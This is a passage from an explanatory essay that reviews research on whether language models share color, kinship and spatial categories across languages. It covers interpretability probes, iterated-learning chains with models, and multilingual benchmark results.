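The sums run over all pairs. Like a correlation, the result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

They used this number to measure both *perceptual alignment* and *cross-lingual agreement*. For perceptual alignment, one table comes from the model and the other from distances in CIELAB. For cross-lingual agreement, both tables come from the model, one from descriptions in, say, English and the other from Korean descriptions of the same colors. Agreement is high if colors with similar vectors in English also have similar vectors in Korean.

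A model with entirely separate English and Korean color structures of the same shape would score 1 on cross-lingual agreement, even if its English and Korean vectors for each color were far apart. High agreement therefore can't establish that the two languages share a structure, though low agreement would be evidence against it.

These are the results, where "start" means the fixed vectors before the first layer:

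| Model | Perceptual alignment, highest | Perceptual alignment, last layer | Cross-lingual agreement, start | Cross-lingual agreement, middle | Cross-lingual agreement, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
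| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PaliGemma 2 (3 billion) | | | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The figures for perceptual alignment are averages over five random samples of 122 English descriptions, so they don't measure alignment in the other nine languages. Loyola and colleagues describe this alignment as peaking in early to intermediate layers, but in these samples Llama, Mistral and Qwen all peaked at the start, before the models had processed the descriptions. Their best match to CIELAB therefore comes mostly from the fixed vectors of the words.

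Cross-lingual agreement was also highest at the start, but it didn't always decline steadily afterwards. In the larger Gemma model, it fell to 0.13 in the middle and then rose to 0.47.

### Is the shared structure linguistic?

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a color geometry that is partly shared across languages and reflects how people write about colors more than how colors look. The measurements support the claim that the shared geometry isn't mainly CIELAB. If the English and Korean tables each had an alignment of 0.25 with CIELAB and nothing else in common, their alignment with each other would be only about 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.06. The measured agreement is many times higher, so the languages must share something besides CIELAB distances.

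Part of the agreement between languages could come from spelling rather than from a common way of writing about color. "Orange" is the same word in English, French and German, and a model with one vocabulary for all languages starts from the same vector each time. People also borrow words, and the Portuguese descriptions include "navy". Eight of the ten languages are European, and seven use the Latin alphabet, so 21 of the 45 possible pairs of languages share an alphabet. Loyola and colleagues list similar tokens as one cause of the early agreement. They report only averages over pairs, so we can't tell whether English agrees with Korean as well as it does with French.

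Another part of the agreement could come from the people who wrote the descriptions. English speakers say "light blue" and "dark blue", and Spanish speakers say *azul claro* and *azul oscuro*. Each pair shares a word, so its two averaged vectors will be similar in both languages, even if the model's word vectors are arbitrary. Giving each word a random vector and measuring the agreement again would show how much of the 0.56 to 0.71 depends on anything the models learned. Loyola and colleagues report random and shuffled baselines only for the comparison with CIELAB.

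The low perceptual alignment also needs careful interpretation. English descriptions containing a basic color term, such as "bright red", had an alignment of 0.31 to 0.41, while descriptions like "dull teal" had only 0.07 to 0.10. The models received the descriptions alone, with no indication that "shark skin" was meant as a color. Like the similarity tables of Abdou and colleagues, the measure can also understate information that a model encodes in a small part of each vector.

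The alignment score also depends on how one combines the tokens' vectors. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token's vector instead of the average, the highest alignment fell to 0.03 for the smaller Gemma model but rose to 0.24 for Llama. They acknowledge that this kind of score can change under transformations that leave a model's behavior the same.

To check whether the geometry matters in practice, Loyola and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's vectors, on six color tasks. The most impressive result is 96.7% accuracy for Mistral at telling warm colors from cool ones. But guessing would get half of the answers right, and a probe that could recognize the words for red, yellow, green and blue would do very well. The probe did best at layer 6, while Mistral's perceptual alignment peaked before the first layer in the 122-description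 samples. This conflicts with Loyola and colleagues' claim that the accuracy occurred exactly where alignment peaks.

They also report a correlation of 0.70 between alignment and accuracy across the layers of Llama, for a separate set of imaginative color names from a website. This is one of 120 such correlations, of which 15 (12.5%) were statistically significant. If there were no relationship, we would expect about six to be significant by chance. There may well be a connection, but 0.70 is a favorable example, because the average size of the correlations was 0.38.

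Both scores also tended to fall at layers where a few directions accounted for most of the differences between vectors. Loyola and colleagues think the models lose finer distinctions there as they prepare to predict the next word. It's also possible that the models keep them, but a few large, irrelevant directions dominate the distances between vectors and hide the distinctions. In that case, the models could still use the color information.

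### Do models pass through English?

Research on multilingual models in general gives a better idea of how a shared structure might work. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English. In one test, the models saw four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "flower", and had to supply the Chinese.

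They used the *logit lens*, which takes a vector from a middle layer and turns it into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no sensible word appeared in the first 40. The English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. German, French and Russian gave similar results.

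Wendler and colleagues think that the model works with concepts that are biased toward English, rather than translating everything into English. The logit lens can express a vector only as a word, so it would show a word even for a vector that stood for the concept of a flower in no particular language. In a model trained mostly on English, the closest word is likely to be English. They also found that much of the middle-layer vector had little bearing on the next word.

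Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked how often the English equivalent of each word showed up in the logit lens. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya, a model trained on 23 languages. It happened mostly with nouns and verbs, and much less with grammatical words.

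Schut and colleagues also *steered* the models by adding a vector to the middle layers to push the output toward a topic. To steer toward love, for example, they added the model's vector for "love" minus its vector for "hate". Vectors made from English words worked better than vectors made from words in the language the model was writing in. They take this as evidence that the models choose their content words in English. It might also mean that a model trained on more English text has learned more precise English vectors, which would work better even in a language-neutral space. In another test, they blended the vectors for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English. The answers remained about as accurate and mainly their language changed, as one would expect if the model stores the fact and the language separately.

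If models favor English because most of their training text is English, a model trained mostly on another language should favor that language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. When it processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mixture, and its middle layers were not clearly closer to any one language. The logit lens usually gave symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet in every model, including BLOOM, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. So a model can share meanings between languages without any language dominating. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports this. It retrained models on different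 proportions of English and found that shared representations formed even when no language was dominant.

Wu and colleagues found the most sharing in the middle layers, whereas Loyola and colleagues found the most at the start. The difference in material probably explains much of this. A model has to combine many words to work out what a sentence means, so translated sentences can become alike only after some processing, while the meaning of "dark green" is mostly in the two words. The measures also differed, since Wu and colleagues compared a sentence directly with its translation, and Loyola and colleagues compared patterns of similarity. Both results fit a finding that *LangFIR* (2026) reports from earlier work, that structure specific to one language appears mainly in the later layers.

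### Moving a concept from one language to another

Changing a model's vectors to see whether its output changes is a stronger test of shared concepts than finding similar vectors across languages, because the model may not use that similarity. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Meanings Meet* on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 26 points during its training. They had it translate a word such as "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, and averaged its vectors for the concept over several such language pairs. Then they asked it to translate "skirt" from Estonian to French and replaced its vectors partway through with the average for "mill". If the model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the concept has carried over into a language that wasn't used to make the average.

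When Körner and colleagues inserted a concept vector averaged over other languages, the model produced the concept about as accurately as it translated the same word normally, or more accurately, for most language pairs. This was already true early in training. They compared these vectors with ones from a task where the model only copied English words. For output in Russian or Chinese, the English vectors did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. That is hard to explain if English is the only route between languages.

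The shared concepts were not equally accessible in every language. Inserting them helped least when the output was Russian, which made up 2% to 3% of the training text, and most when it was English. The averaging also changed some meanings. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado". With the averaged vectors it wrote "attorney", presumably because few other languages use one word for both. Körner and colleagues conclude that averaging keeps the most widely shared sense of a word and loses senses specific to one language pair.

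Other research suggests that models process a question in the language it is asked in. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested, and concludes that models are "locally monolingual". This is weaker evidence about what happens internally, because a question can lose some of its meaning in translation before the model reads it.

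### When one language changes another

A shared space could also be shaped by every language that went into it. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German, and kept the models otherwise as similar as possible. The vectors of separately trained models aren't directly comparable, so they rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Then they measured where each of 1,000 different English concepts lay between the ends of 50 contrasts, such as white and red or sacred and secular.

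In all 32 comparisons, English concepts differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between English-only models trained from different random starting points. The gap was largest on average in the middle layers. It remained but was smaller when both models had seen the same amount of English, with a median of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.53 when the bilingual models had seen half as much. A second language therefore seems to change how a model represents English, even in the layers where other researchers find the most sharing between languages.

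The researchers didn't test whether the differences changed what the models wrote, so the effect may not matter much in practice. They also trained only one model for each combination of second language and training condition, and much larger models might behave differently. Still, the result makes it harder to classify structures as either shared or separate, because a structure that all languages share could have shifted somewhat toward each of them.

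### What each account implies for two blues

Take the two Russian blues, dark *siniy* and light *goluboy*. Suppose a model reads the color codes of a light blue and a dark blue, once in an English question and once in a Russian one. The accounts imply different things about its vectors:

| Account | The two blues in the middle layers | Where the Russian boundary appears |
|---|---|---|
| The model works through English words | Both close to "blue", whatever the language of the question | In the last layers |
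| The model works with language-neutral concepts | As far apart in English as in Russian | In the last layers |
| The model works in the language of the question | Further apart in Russian than in English | Already in the middle layers |
| Training languages reshape shared concepts | Further apart in a model that learned Russian, even when the question is in English | Partly in the middle layers |

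GPT-4's Russian naming map is evidence against the simplest version of the English account, in which the model keeps only the word "blue" and translates it, but it doesn't rule out subtler versions. A vector whose nearest word is "blue" can also carry information about lightness. And since every layer can draw on the earlier tokens, the last layers could use the color code in the question to choose the Russian word.

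GPT-4's overuse of *goluboy* ("light blue") may reflect interference from English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites research in which models struggled with tasks whose correct answer depends on the language, often translating directly from English. The overuse would fit a language-neutral account equally well if GPT-4 had the right structure but had seen too little Russian to place the boundary between light and dark blue correctly.

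The studies of English and shared concepts can't settle the matter because their materials don't include cases like this one. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words with a one-token English equivalent and translated them into Russian, so every Russian word had an English counterpart. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns. If someone averaged a model's vectors for *goluboy* with those for its translations in languages that have one word for blue, the effect should be the same as with *avocat*, and the Russian distinction would probably disappear. The averaging would have removed it, so its absence wouldn't show that the model lacks the distinction.

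Loyola and colleagues come closer, since their data includes 200 Russian descriptions and their list of Russian basic color terms has both words for blue. They would need to compare pairs of blues that are equally far apart in CIELAB, some straddling the Russian boundary and some falling on one side of it, and check at each layer whether the straddling pairs are further apart in Russian than in English. This would parallel the experiment in which Winawer and colleagues timed Russian speakers. Inserting vectors could then show whether the difference affects the model's answers. If the vector for a light blue from a Russian question made the model more likely to answer "light blue" than "blue" in English, the distinction would have carried over from Russian to English.

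## Whether models favor some color categories without copying a language

When models name colors in English, Russian or Vietnamese, the resulting color maps could come entirely from text in those languages. But when Imel and Zaslavsky had models name colors in English, a few of the maps looked more like Mayoruna's than English's. Perhaps some ways of dividing colors are easier for models to learn than others, whatever languages their training text contains. This would be roughly like the inborn sense of similarity that Quine described.

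An ordinary naming test can't show whether a model favors some color categories, because a model trained on a great deal of English will use English color words roughly as English speakers do either way. Such a preference should matter more when a learner has only a few examples and has to guess the rest. One learner's guesses are noisy, so psychologists have each learner in a chain learn from the previous learner's guesses, and a shared preference affects the guesses again at each step.

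### How a chain of learners reveals a preference

In *iterated learning*, a person sees a few labeled examples and uses them to label new items. Some of those labels become the examples for the next person, and so on. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people passed on a relation between two quantities this way. Whatever the starting relation, within one to four generations people were passing on a straight line in which one quantity rises with the other.

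Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. They assume that each learner begins with a *prior*, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner has seen any examples. After seeing examples *d*, the learner revises the probability of each language *h* by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

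The learner then picks a language at random according to the revised probabilities and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Suppose that, at some point in the chain, the chance that a learner speaks each language happens to equal the prior. The chance that the next learner picks *h* is then

Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where the sums run over all the sets of examples a learner might see. The last step works because the probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might produce add up to 1. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. If learners can also get from any language to any other, the chain reaches the prior from every starting point. The first examples affect only the first few learners, while the prior affects all of them.

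Suppose two vocabularies, A and B, have two words each and agree on only half of the colors. Each learner hears the name of one color chosen at random, and speakers use the wrong word 10% of the time. Learners initially give A a probability of 70%. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of ending up with A is 49% for the first learner, 64% for the second and 68% for the third, and it then settles at 70%.

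This depends on the learners picking at random. If they always take the most probable vocabulary instead, the same example comes out differently:

| Initial probability of A | Learners who finally use A, if they pick at random | Learners who finally use A, if they take the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 92% |
| 85% | 85% | 92% |

Learners of the second kind turn a slight preference into a strong one, so the end of the chain shows which vocabulary they prefer but not how strongly. Griffiths and Kalish point out that weak preferences could therefore produce strong regularities across languages.

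They also assume that all the learners have the same prior, that they know how speakers choose their examples, and that each one learns from a single speaker. Perfors and Navarro, in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, relax another assumption, that languages are independent of the world, and find that the outcome then depends on what people talk about as well as on the prior. For color, this means the choice of chips could affect where a chain ends up.

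The prior also covers more than inborn biases. Griffiths and Kalish say that it combines everything that makes a language easier or harder to learn, including memory limits and what the learner knows from other domains. A chain of adult English speakers would therefore converge on a prior that English may have helped to form.

### People passing on invented color words

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran such chains with 390 people in Berkeley. Each of the 30 chains had 13 learners and a vocabulary of two to six invented words. Each learner saw six labeled color chips per word and, with these still on the screen, chose one of the words for each of the 330 chips. The computer drew the next learner's examples at random from these answers. Twenty chains began with words assigned to chips at random. The other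 ten began with neat but unnatural divisions, five into vertical strips of hue and five into horizontal bands of lightness.

In the random chains, the words soon covered compact regions. Xu and colleagues compared the results with the World Color Survey using the *variation of information*, which is zero when two maps group the chips in the same way and grows as the groupings diverge. From the fourth learner onward, the chains' maps differed from those of the survey languages about as much as the survey languages' maps differ from one another.

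Any division into compact categories would be closer to a real language than a random division, so Xu and colleagues also shifted the final maps along the hues, as in the earlier rotation test. The shifted maps fitted the survey languages significantly worse, which means people in the chains had settled on particular boundaries as well as compact categories.

All the participants spoke English, and the chains moved closer to English as they went on. To see if the participants were just using English categories, Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to name the chips with "black", "white", "red", "green", "yellow" and "blue". These nine maps were much closer to one another than to the chains' final maps. But the comparison includes chains with only two or three words, which could not have matched a six-word map even if the learners had been thinking in English throughout, so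 it is weaker evidence against copying English than it seems.

Xu and colleagues say they cannot separate a general human bias from the effects of knowing English, or of knowing any language. To do so, they would need chains of speakers of many languages, including languages of non-industrial societies, a task they compare in difficulty to the World Color Survey.

### The same experiment with language models

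A language model can take the place of each person in a chain, as GPT-4 does in Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths's *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). The model's parameters never change. It sees the examples in its prompt, answers, and then starts over with a new prompt whose examples are based on its previous answers. Using the chain to find the model's prior assumes that learning from examples in a prompt works like Bayesian inference.

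Imel and Zaslavsky used this method to repeat the color experiment with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They took the starting examples for two to six words from Xu's random chains and added a 14-word version for comparison with English. The prompt never mentioned color. It listed each chip's red, green and blue values as "Features", followed by a made-up label such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". The model then labeled all 330 chips, one per request, choosing from the allowed words. Imel and Zaslavsky drew new examples from its answers and repeated the process for up to 13 generations.

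All four models reorganized the random labels into more efficient vocabularies, with a better trade-off between using few distinctions and representing colors accurately. They came close to the limit of efficiency after about four generations, much as people did. Gemini's final vocabularies covered about the same range of complexity as the human languages and the human chains. The other three models' final vocabularies were all at the simple end of that range, with few distinctions.

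The smaller models did worse. Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Nineteen of the chains ended with a single word for all colors, and the other ended with two words.

This kind of collapse is a known problem. In an experiment that *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyzes, people learned an artificial language with 27 signals, and within ten generations only two to five were left. When the experimenters removed words with several meanings from the examples, the chains kept far more signals. Speakers of a real language have a reason to keep their words distinct because they need to be understood. According to Imel and Zaslavsky, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) found that simulated learners developed efficient color vocabularies when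 they also had to communicate with one another.

The models in the color chains had no such reason, and their final vocabularies may not have been stable. Many chains first gained complexity and then slowly lost it while staying close to the limit of efficiency, so some may have been partway to collapsing into a single word when they ended after thirteen generations. A single word for every color is perfectly efficient, because it conveys nothing and has no complexity. Being close to the limit therefore does not by itself make a vocabulary humanlike.

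### Checks on the result

In the rotation test, shifting Gemini's final maps sideways made them significantly less efficient and less like the survey languages, but the results for Gemma, Qwen and Llama were less conclusive. The evidence that a model favors boundaries in particular places, and not only compact categories, therefore comes mostly from Gemini.

Imel and Zaslavsky also replaced the model with a very simple program, which gave each chip the label of the example whose three numbers were closest. In the 14-word version, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient than the program's and closer to human languages, while the other models matched human languages less well than the program did. The comparison is useful, but the models also performed worst in this version. They had to use 84 examples, and when Imel and Zaslavsky asked them to repeat the labels they had just been shown,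 only Gemini reached 80% accuracy, and only some of the time. With up to six words, all four models consistently reached 80%.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show how the end of a chain can fail to reveal a preference. In one task, a model is told how many of 10 coin flips came up heads and predicts the number in 100 flips. A computer then simulates 10 new flips using the predicted proportion, and the cycle repeats. Zhu and Griffiths had found that GPT-4's chains ended at all heads or all tails, which would suggest that the model expects coins to be completely biased.

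Cui and Yu noticed that a model with no expectations would do the same if it repeated the proportion it had seen. Chance moves the proportion up and down until it reaches 0% or 100%, after which it can't change. If seven of the first ten flips are heads, 70% of such chains would end at all heads. They recommend starting chains from different points, since a true prior should produce the same result from each. GPT-4o mini's results depended heavily on the starting point, while those of Llama 3.1 and two Claude models did not.

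Xu and colleagues started their chains from strips and bands as well as random labels, but Imel and Zaslavsky report only chains that began at random. If Gemini also turned neat horizontal bands of lightness into humanlike categories, that would be much better evidence of a standing preference. If it kept the bands, the existing result might only show how Gemini organizes random labels.

The procedure may also have influenced the outcome. Each request included the model's ten previous answers, to imitate a person's short-term memory, and chains collapsed more often without them. The open models answered with settings that make probable words even more probable. This makes them more like the learners who always choose the most probable option, so it could have exaggerated any preference they had for simple vocabularies.

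### Circles instead of colors

If the models have a general preference for efficient categories, it should not be limited to color. Imel and Zaslavsky tested Gemini on 64 circles of eight sizes, each with a line drawn from the center to the edge at one of eight angles. Starting from random labels with four allowed words, Gemini developed increasingly compact categories based on both size and angle.

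They describe the test as preliminary. It used one model and one vocabulary size and did not measure efficiency, so it shows only that Gemini's categories became more orderly. The simple program that copies the closest example would probably also produce compact groups of circles.

Gemini did not do well when Imel and Zaslavsky described each circle by numbers for its radius and angle, so they switched to pictures. They think this is because people often write colors as numbers on the web, while probably no text links pairs of numbers like these to how a circle looks. If that is right, Gemini did well on the color task partly because its training text included color codes.

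### A bias or a memory of human usage?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are "not merely mimicking patterns in their training data". The invented words do rule out the simplest kind of mimicry, in which a model completes "Tovo" as it would complete "green". The results are also unlike English in some ways. These are the survey languages closest to where Gemini ended up, in one example chain for each number of allowed words:

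| Words allowed | Closest language in the World Color Survey |
|---|---|
| 2 | Ejagam |
| 3 | Wobé |
| 4 | Mayoruna |
| 5 | Jicaque |
| 6 | Paya |
| 14 | Chiquitano |

Gemini can hardly have learned six unwritten languages well enough to reproduce their color categories, much less chosen among them according to the number of words available. (English could not appear in the table, because the survey does not include it.)

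But a model could use what it learned about color from its training text without copying any one vocabulary. Colors are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1, so Gemini may well have recognized them as colors, even though the prompt called them "Features". It could then draw on what it had learned from web pages about which of these colors people call by the same name, describe in similar terms or use for similar things. With only four words, it could group the colors by that similarity and arrive at a sensible vocabulary that nobody had taught it. This would also explain why Gemini did better than the program that compares the raw numbers.

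Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient than those of the people in Xu's chains, and closer to the survey languages. This would be surprising if the model had only a weak version of a human bias, but less so if it had absorbed the color usage of a very large number of people. However, the difference may also be because human learners were noisier.

Imel and Zaslavsky picked the four models for naming colors well in English, so the choice of models doesn't help to separate these explanations. They also ran the chains only with red, green and blue values, because the models had named colors poorly from CIELAB coordinates.

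One test would be to swap the red and blue values of every color without telling the model. A learner that treats the values only as positions in a space would group the colors as before, because the swap doesn't change the distances between them. A model that recognizes the values as colors would mistake reds for blues, so its boundaries should fit the human categories for the swapped colors better than those for the original colors.

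Imel and Zaslavsky call the origin of the bias "unclear" and list training data, instruction tuning and model size as possible sources. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) offers a more general candidate. It describes language model training as compression, in which the model first takes in information and then slowly approaches the best possible trade-off between what it keeps and what it discards. A model trained this way might prefer efficient categories of any kind. However, the paper doesn't study color, and compressing text well doesn't guarantee dividing colors well.

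The evidence that models are not simply copying a language is fairly strong, at least for Gemini, but the evidence that they have a bias independent of human color language is much weaker. Griffiths and Kalish's definition of a prior would include a preference that Gemini picked up from text about color, so even a perfectly run chain would not distinguish such a preference from an independent bias.

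### What a shared bias would settle

If people and models share a bias toward certain color categories, that would help Goodman answer the complaint that entrenchment is an accident of language. If every generation of learners pulls its vocabulary toward the same kinds of categories, it is no accident that those categories have long records of use. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes a computer model in which languages develop similar color categories without contact because their speakers share the same biases.

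If a chain of learners converged fully, the same reasoning would make Goodman's appeal to past practice redundant. The chain would keep no trace of its starting vocabulary, so the record of what earlier learners did would reflect only the prior they share with present learners. Quine would then be right to start from the sense of similarity.

Real languages seem far from that limit, or their differences would be harder to explain. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners pick at random, the number of examples affects how fast a chain reaches its end point, but not what that end point is. Xu's participants saw six examples per word, while a child hears color words for years, so a community can pass on its own boundaries for a very long time. A language model reads far more English about color than any child hears, so a bias can have little effect on its answers in English. The bias should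 matter more for new words and for languages with very little text.

The theory predicts that even fully converged chains will produce a range of vocabularies, with frequencies set by the prior, rather than a single one. In the two-vocabulary illustration, 30% of learners still use B at the end. In the experiments, the researchers also set the maximum number of words in advance, and Gemini's result resembled a different language for each maximum.

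So a shared bias would rule out scattered categories, and presumably "grue", but it would not decide between English "green" and the Berinmo word centered near yellow. Both words cover compact regions, and both come from vocabularies that people have been able to learn. If a model's examples fit both words, something else, such as the language of the question or the balance of its training text, would have to determine which category it projects.

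## Variation beyond color: kinship, space, containers and emotions

With CIELAB and the World Color Survey, researchers can see exactly where two color vocabularies differ and which one a model's answers resemble. They have more limited resources for studying kinship, spatial relations, containers and emotions.

### Kinship

English words for siblings specify sex but not whether the sibling is older or younger than the speaker. The Javanese word for a younger sibling specifies age but not sex, according to *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025). The English word "brother" therefore covers younger and older brothers, while the Javanese word covers younger brothers and younger sisters. Neither category contains the other, so they can conflict in the same way as English "green" and the Berinmo word centered near yellow.

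Kinship has no perceptual space, but the family tree is a good substitute. People can identify any relative by a chain of births and marriages, such as "mother's older brother", even if their language has no single word for him. The main comparative study, by Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012), starts from such a tree. According to *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), their tree has 33 relatives across five generations around one speaker. Korean needs two versions because some of its terms depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Kemp and Regier concluded that kinship vocabularies reflect general principles of communication, and later made a similar argument for color as part of Zaslavsky's group.

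Data on kinship words are also plentiful. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a 2022 collection that covers 198 kinship concepts in 699 languages. It contains 1,911 words and 37,370 *lexical gaps*, cases where a language has no single word for a concept.

A family tree identifies each relative but, unlike a color space, doesn't show which relatives are alike. A mother's brother and a father's brother are equally far from the speaker on the tree, and whether they belong in the same category may depend on what matters to a community, such as who inherits from whom. The tree gives researchers a common way to describe kinship categories, but little reason to expect the same categories everywhere.

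To find out whether models keep such distinctions, Pardasani and Singh asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil or Korean. The prompts were in English and named the relative exactly, for example "father's elder brother". Hindi speakers call him *tau* and a father's younger brother *chacha*, where English speakers say "uncle" for both. A message counted as correct if it contained an accepted word for that relative in the right script:

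| Model | Messages with a correct kinship term |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49% |
| Sarvam-M | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% |

Two of the models were also given a multiple-choice version, and both did far better. GPT-OSS chose the right term for 91% of the relatives and Llama for 78%. These scores don't show that the models could distinguish similar terms, because the wrong options were not chosen to be close to the right one. A model could pick *tau* from a list without being able to distinguish it from *chacha*.

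Some of the failures have little to do with categories. Llama answered every Korean prompt in Latin letters, which accounts for 162 of its 350 failures. In Hindi and Tamil it was right 37% of the time.

Other errors look more like the influence of English categories. GPT-OSS wrote *dadiji*, a father's mother, when the prompt specified a mother's mother, but it was right every time about a father's mother. One would expect this if the model reduced "mother's mother" to "grandmother" and then used the most common Hindi word for a grandmother. Across the five models, Hindi messages were correct 43 percentage points more often for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. The gap was 90 points for GPT-OSS and only 3 for GLM-5.1, so not every model shows this pattern.

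In Korean the average gap was 4 points, which is too small to mean much. The comparable gap in Tamil was 9 points, even though Tamil uses the same word for both sides of the family in four of the five pairs.

A model could also favor a common Hindi word over a rarer one without any influence from English. Because the prompts were in English, the experiment doesn't test what a model does when a Hindi speaker describes the relative in Hindi. Still, the answer often lacked the right category even when the prompt described the relative exactly.

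### In, on and "fitted on"

English speakers say that a cup is on a table and a ring is on a finger. Korean speakers often describe the ring with a verb that means "fitted on". The linguist Soonja Choi and the psychologist Melissa Bowerman made this contrast well known. Korean groups tight fits together, whether English speakers describe them with "on", like the ring, or with "in", like a cassette in its case.

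Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets* that researchers have no standard way to represent all possible spatial relations, as they do for colors with the color chart and for kin with the family tree. Most researchers use a set of 71 drawings by Bowerman and Eric Pederson, who chose them to find the limits of "in" and "on". A survey with these drawings will detect differences around those two relations well but may miss others.

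Li and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label these drawings and 149 others in 23 languages. For seven of the languages, they could compare its labels with those of at least 13 speakers. In six, more than 90% of the model's labels matched what at least one speaker had said. That is a generous standard. On average, only about half of the speakers had given the same label as the model, but speakers also disagree with one another. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the model came close to the best score that any single set of labels could get.

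Korean was the exception. For 15 of the 71 drawings, the model answered with *-e*, a general particle of location that no Korean speaker had used on its own. In Spanish, it also labeled 41 drawings with *en*, which can mean "in", "on" or "at", where speakers often used a more specific word, such as *sobre* ("on") for the cup on the table.

In these errors, the model seems to have used the most general word available. They are not simply English distinctions in translation, since *en* covers both "in" and "on". The prompt's request for "a single spatial term" may have encouraged this, because a Korean verb like "fitted on" is not an obvious candidate. The prompt also included an English label for every drawing, with an instruction not to translate the labels.

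When Li and colleagues removed the drawings and left only the names of the objects and the English labels, the scores hardly changed (0.90 against 0.91 for the seven languages). So the model can name a relation from the words "cup" and "table" alone, presumably because text about cups and tables usually describes it. Similarly, models do well on color using only text. A high score on the spatial task therefore shows that the model knows how speakers describe familiar pairs of objects, but not that it would apply the Korean category to a new object whose tightness of fit it had to judge.

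There is some evidence that the model keeps differences between languages. Li and colleagues calculated how far each of 16 languages was from the nearest of five others, once from the model's labels and once from human ones. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.49. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.83, and the human labels came from only one speaker per language.

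### In front of and behind

Spatial words also differ in the viewpoint they assume. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) summarizes the linguist Stephen Levinson's conclusion, from studies of more than forty languages, that there are three main systems. In one, "behind the chair" means on the side with the backrest, whichever way the chair faces. In another, it means on the far side of the chair from the viewer. The third uses fixed directions, as in "north of the chair". English speakers rarely talk this way about small arrangements, but in some languages it is normal.

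Even languages that rely on the viewer do it differently. Suppose someone is looking at a blue ball on the floor, with a red ball near it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, describe three conventions:

| Convention | If the red ball is nearer the viewer, it is | If the red ball is to the viewer's left, it is |
|---|---|---|
| English | in front of the blue ball | to the left of it |
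| Tamil | in front of the blue ball | to the right of it |
| Hausa | behind the blue ball | to the left of it |

Tamil speakers treat the blue ball as if it were a person facing them, so its right is on their left. Hausa speakers treat it as if it were a person facing the same way they are. All of them see the same scene, so we can't tell from perception which description is right.

Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o computer-drawn scenes and asked questions such as whether one object was in front of another, in 109 languages. They compared the probability that the model gave to "yes" with the answer that each convention predicts. In these results, a lower number means a better match:

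| Convention | Asked in English | Asked in Tamil | Asked in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Hausa | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

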